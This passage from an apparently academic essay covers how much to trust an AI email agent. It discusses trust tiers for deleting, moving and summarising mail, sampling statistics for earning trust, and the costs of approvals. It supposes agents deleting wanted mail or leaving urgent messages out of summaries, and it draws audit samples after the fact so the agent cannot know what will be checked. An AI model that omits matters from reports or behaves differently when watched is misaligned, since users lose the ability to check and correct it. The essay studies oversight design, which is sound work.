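| which attachments to move | a file the user needs is in the backup | the user can fetch it | untrusted, and safe |
| which messages to delete as promotions | the agent deletes a message the user wanted | the user can restore it within 30 days, but looks at only a sample | trusted for the messages nobody looks at |
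| which old mail to delete, with no protected folder or recovery area | the document is gone for good | a check after deletion comes too late | the user decides |
| what to include in a weekly summary | the agent leaves out an urgent message | only someone who reads all the mail would notice | trusted |

The second row shows that one choice can need both labels. The user is safe from any bad deletion they notice in time but depends on the agent for the rest. In the last row, no limit on the agent's tools would help, because the danger is that the agent will leave something out of the summary. Unless the user has grounds to trust the summary, they have to read the mail themselves.

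### Moving a choice from untrusted to trusted

The calculus counts a change of label from untrusted to trusted as a refinement, but only evidence can justify it.

A cautious user who wants promotions deleted could begin in the advisory tier, where the agent proposes a list and deletes nothing without approval. Suppose the user would let the agent delete on its own if fewer than 1% of the messages it proposes are mistakes. About 300 checked messages without a mistake, such as 50 from each of six jobs, would support that limit with 95% confidence. With one mistake, the user would need about 470. A random sample of 50 messages is much weaker evidence, because an agent with an error rate of exactly 1% would make no mistakes in it about 60% of the time.

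The agent will probably treat all advertisements from one shop alike, so a sample of three hundred of them is little better than a sample of one. The sample needs to include messages that resemble promotions but matter to the user, such as a ticket from an airline that also sends advertisements. If the user draws the sample only after the agent has finished, the agent can't know which deletions the user will examine.

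A record of approvals is weaker evidence than it looks, since the user may have approved mistakes without noticing. To test their own attention, the user can add to the agent's list a few messages they certainly want to keep, then review the list a day or two later. If they approve those too, their earlier approvals are little evidence of the agent's reliability.

Trust in an agent also has to expire. Arora and colleagues would require new tests after every model upgrade, covering the boundaries between the tiers and the conditions for calling in a person as well as accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that some updates made models noticeably worse at meeting unwritten requirements, which supports retesting. After a serious mistake, the choice should likewise return to the advisory tier until the user understands what went wrong.

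This approach is usually too slow for rare but very harmful mistakes, while moving the document to a protected folder takes a minute. The agent then gets more freedom, even though we trust it no more than before.

### What it costs to write, interpret and approve

People delegate to avoid working through the options themselves. A specification with a table of permitted options can still save them work, partly because they don't have to list individual actions. The mailbox specification names two methods and a few conditions, and leaves thousands of decisions about single messages to the agent. Armesto and Kolb observe that institutions already work this way, by approving rules instead of individual actions. The user can also reuse most of the work of writing the specification, because the same protected folder and recovery area will serve for every later job.

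This reply doesn't cover every task. For a quick job with nothing valuable at risk, even a short table is too much trouble, and one sentence will do. Arora and colleagues similarly want the detail to grow with the risk. For open-ended tasks, such as "sort out my correspondence with the landlord", the user can't say in advance what would count as an unacceptable reply. The practical choice is then the advisory tier, where the agent drafts and the user sends, although this is less convenient.

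Ordinary language also blurs the labels. It may be unclear whether a shop's voucher is a promotion, or whether "use your judgment about newsletters" covers a school's weekly bulletin. Armesto and Kolb suggest measuring how much an envelope changes when someone rephrases it. Suppose an agent takes "delete promotions" to cover 10,000 messages, and "clear out the marketing mail" to cover those and another 2,000. The two envelopes share 10,000 of 12,000 messages, which gives a stability of about 83%. A user could try several wordings on a copy of the mailbox and look at the messages where the results differ.

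More careful wording helps only up to a point, partly because models follow each rule less reliably as the prompt gets longer. It is better to rely on words only where a misreading would be tolerable. In the mailbox specification, "promotion" can stay vague because at worst the user loses a message that can be recovered. Misreading "the document" would not be tolerable, so the user identifies the file by moving it to a folder. OpenAI's authority levels suggest also stating how clear a later message must be before it changes a limit. The user could write that a casual remark may widen the meaning of "promotion", but that only an instruction naming the old mail may add that mail to the job.

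The objection about frequent questions is harder to answer. If an agent asks about everything near a boundary, the user may stop reading the questions, in which case requiring approval protects nobody. Tomašev and colleagues raise the same concern, and leave open how many agents one person can oversee without too much fatigue. But they also want agents to question ambiguous requests more often, because an agent that carries out anything not clearly forbidden will pass small misunderstandings down a chain of agents.

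The table of thresholds shows how to partly reconcile the two aims. Suppose the user is tired, so the penalty for each question doubles from half a point to one point. Asking is then never worthwhile for an action that could lose 1 point. For an action that could lose 95 points, the threshold falls only from 99.5% to 98.9%. An agent that made this adjustment would drop its trivial questions and keep nearly all the serious ones.

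The calculation still assumes that the user answers correctly. A user who approves without reading makes the serious questions useless too, so the greatest dangers need a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Under the mailbox specification, the AI asks for approval at most once per job, with a single list, and the mail stays where it is if the user never answers.
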